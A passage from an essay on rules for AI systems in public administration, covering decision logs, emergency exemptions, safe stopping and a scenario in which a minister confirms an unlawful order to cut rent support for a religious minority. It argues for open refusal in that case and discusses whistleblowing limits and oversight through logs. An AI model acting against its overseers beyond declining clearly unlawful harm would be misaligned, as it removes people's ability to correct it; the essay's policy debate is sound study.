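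The record should include the order, the system's warning, the minister's answer and the time of each. British ministerial directions and German written confirmations record some of this. It should also name anyone who used an emergency exemption. Officials deleted their messages about FEMA, so copies should be kept where the minister's staff cannot delete them. A drawback of a detailed log is that a leader who dislikes it may telephone someone who keeps no records.

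Emergencies are the hardest cases to write rules for. If thieves are emptying an account, waiting overnight could cost millions. Acting first makes sense when the action is easy to reverse, such as freezing the account. When an action is both urgent and irreversible, such as shooting down an aircraft, there may be no time to reflect, so people have to think it through beforehand, when they write the rules. Leaders will also be tempted to call everything an emergency. Counting the emergency exemptions each month and having someone outside the department read the list would at least make overuse visible.

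Doing nothing can be dangerous too. Askell and colleagues describe stopping an AI as rarely harmful, which is probably true of a system that writes letters. Business Today reports that Anthropic's policy on potentially dangerous equipment that runs autonomously requires that operators be able to monitor and stop it, and that it remain safe if Claude disconnects. A department that pays people's rent needs a similar arrangement, so that tenants still get their money if the AI stops to wait for an answer.

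### When the leader calmly confirms

Suppose that a month later the same minister orders the system to search the rent records by surname for families from a religious minority and end their support. The system pauses. It tells her how many children live in those households and that the courts will probably find the order unlawful. She thinks about it for a week, discusses it with her advisers, and confirms the order.

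She has had the facts and time to consider them, so the order is not rash and asking her again would achieve nothing. An AI that treats her confirmation as final will carry out the search, perhaps within a minute, and keep a thorough record of it.

Only refusal helps at this point. Anthropic says it wants Claude to refuse to be one of the "many hands" that illegitimate power needs, and German law would require a civil servant to refuse an order like this one. After an open refusal, the minister also knows that she must look elsewhere, and she may find another model or an official like Malek, who counted names for Nixon in a day.

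A judge, a parliament, her own cabinet or some other body then has to hear of the order in time and be able to stop her. The AI probably won't tell them. OpenAI bars its models from whistleblowing on their own initiative, and Askell and colleagues generally prefer that an AI raise concerns or decline rather than do anything more drastic. These limits are sensible for systems that can misread evidence, but they mean the department's log protects the families only if a court or an inspector can already see it. A minimum wait would also help by giving lawyers time to reach a judge before the payments stopped.

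The Athenians reconsidered overnight and spared Mytilene, but they still executed the prisoners Paches had sent them. Thucydides mentions no one those men could have appealed to.
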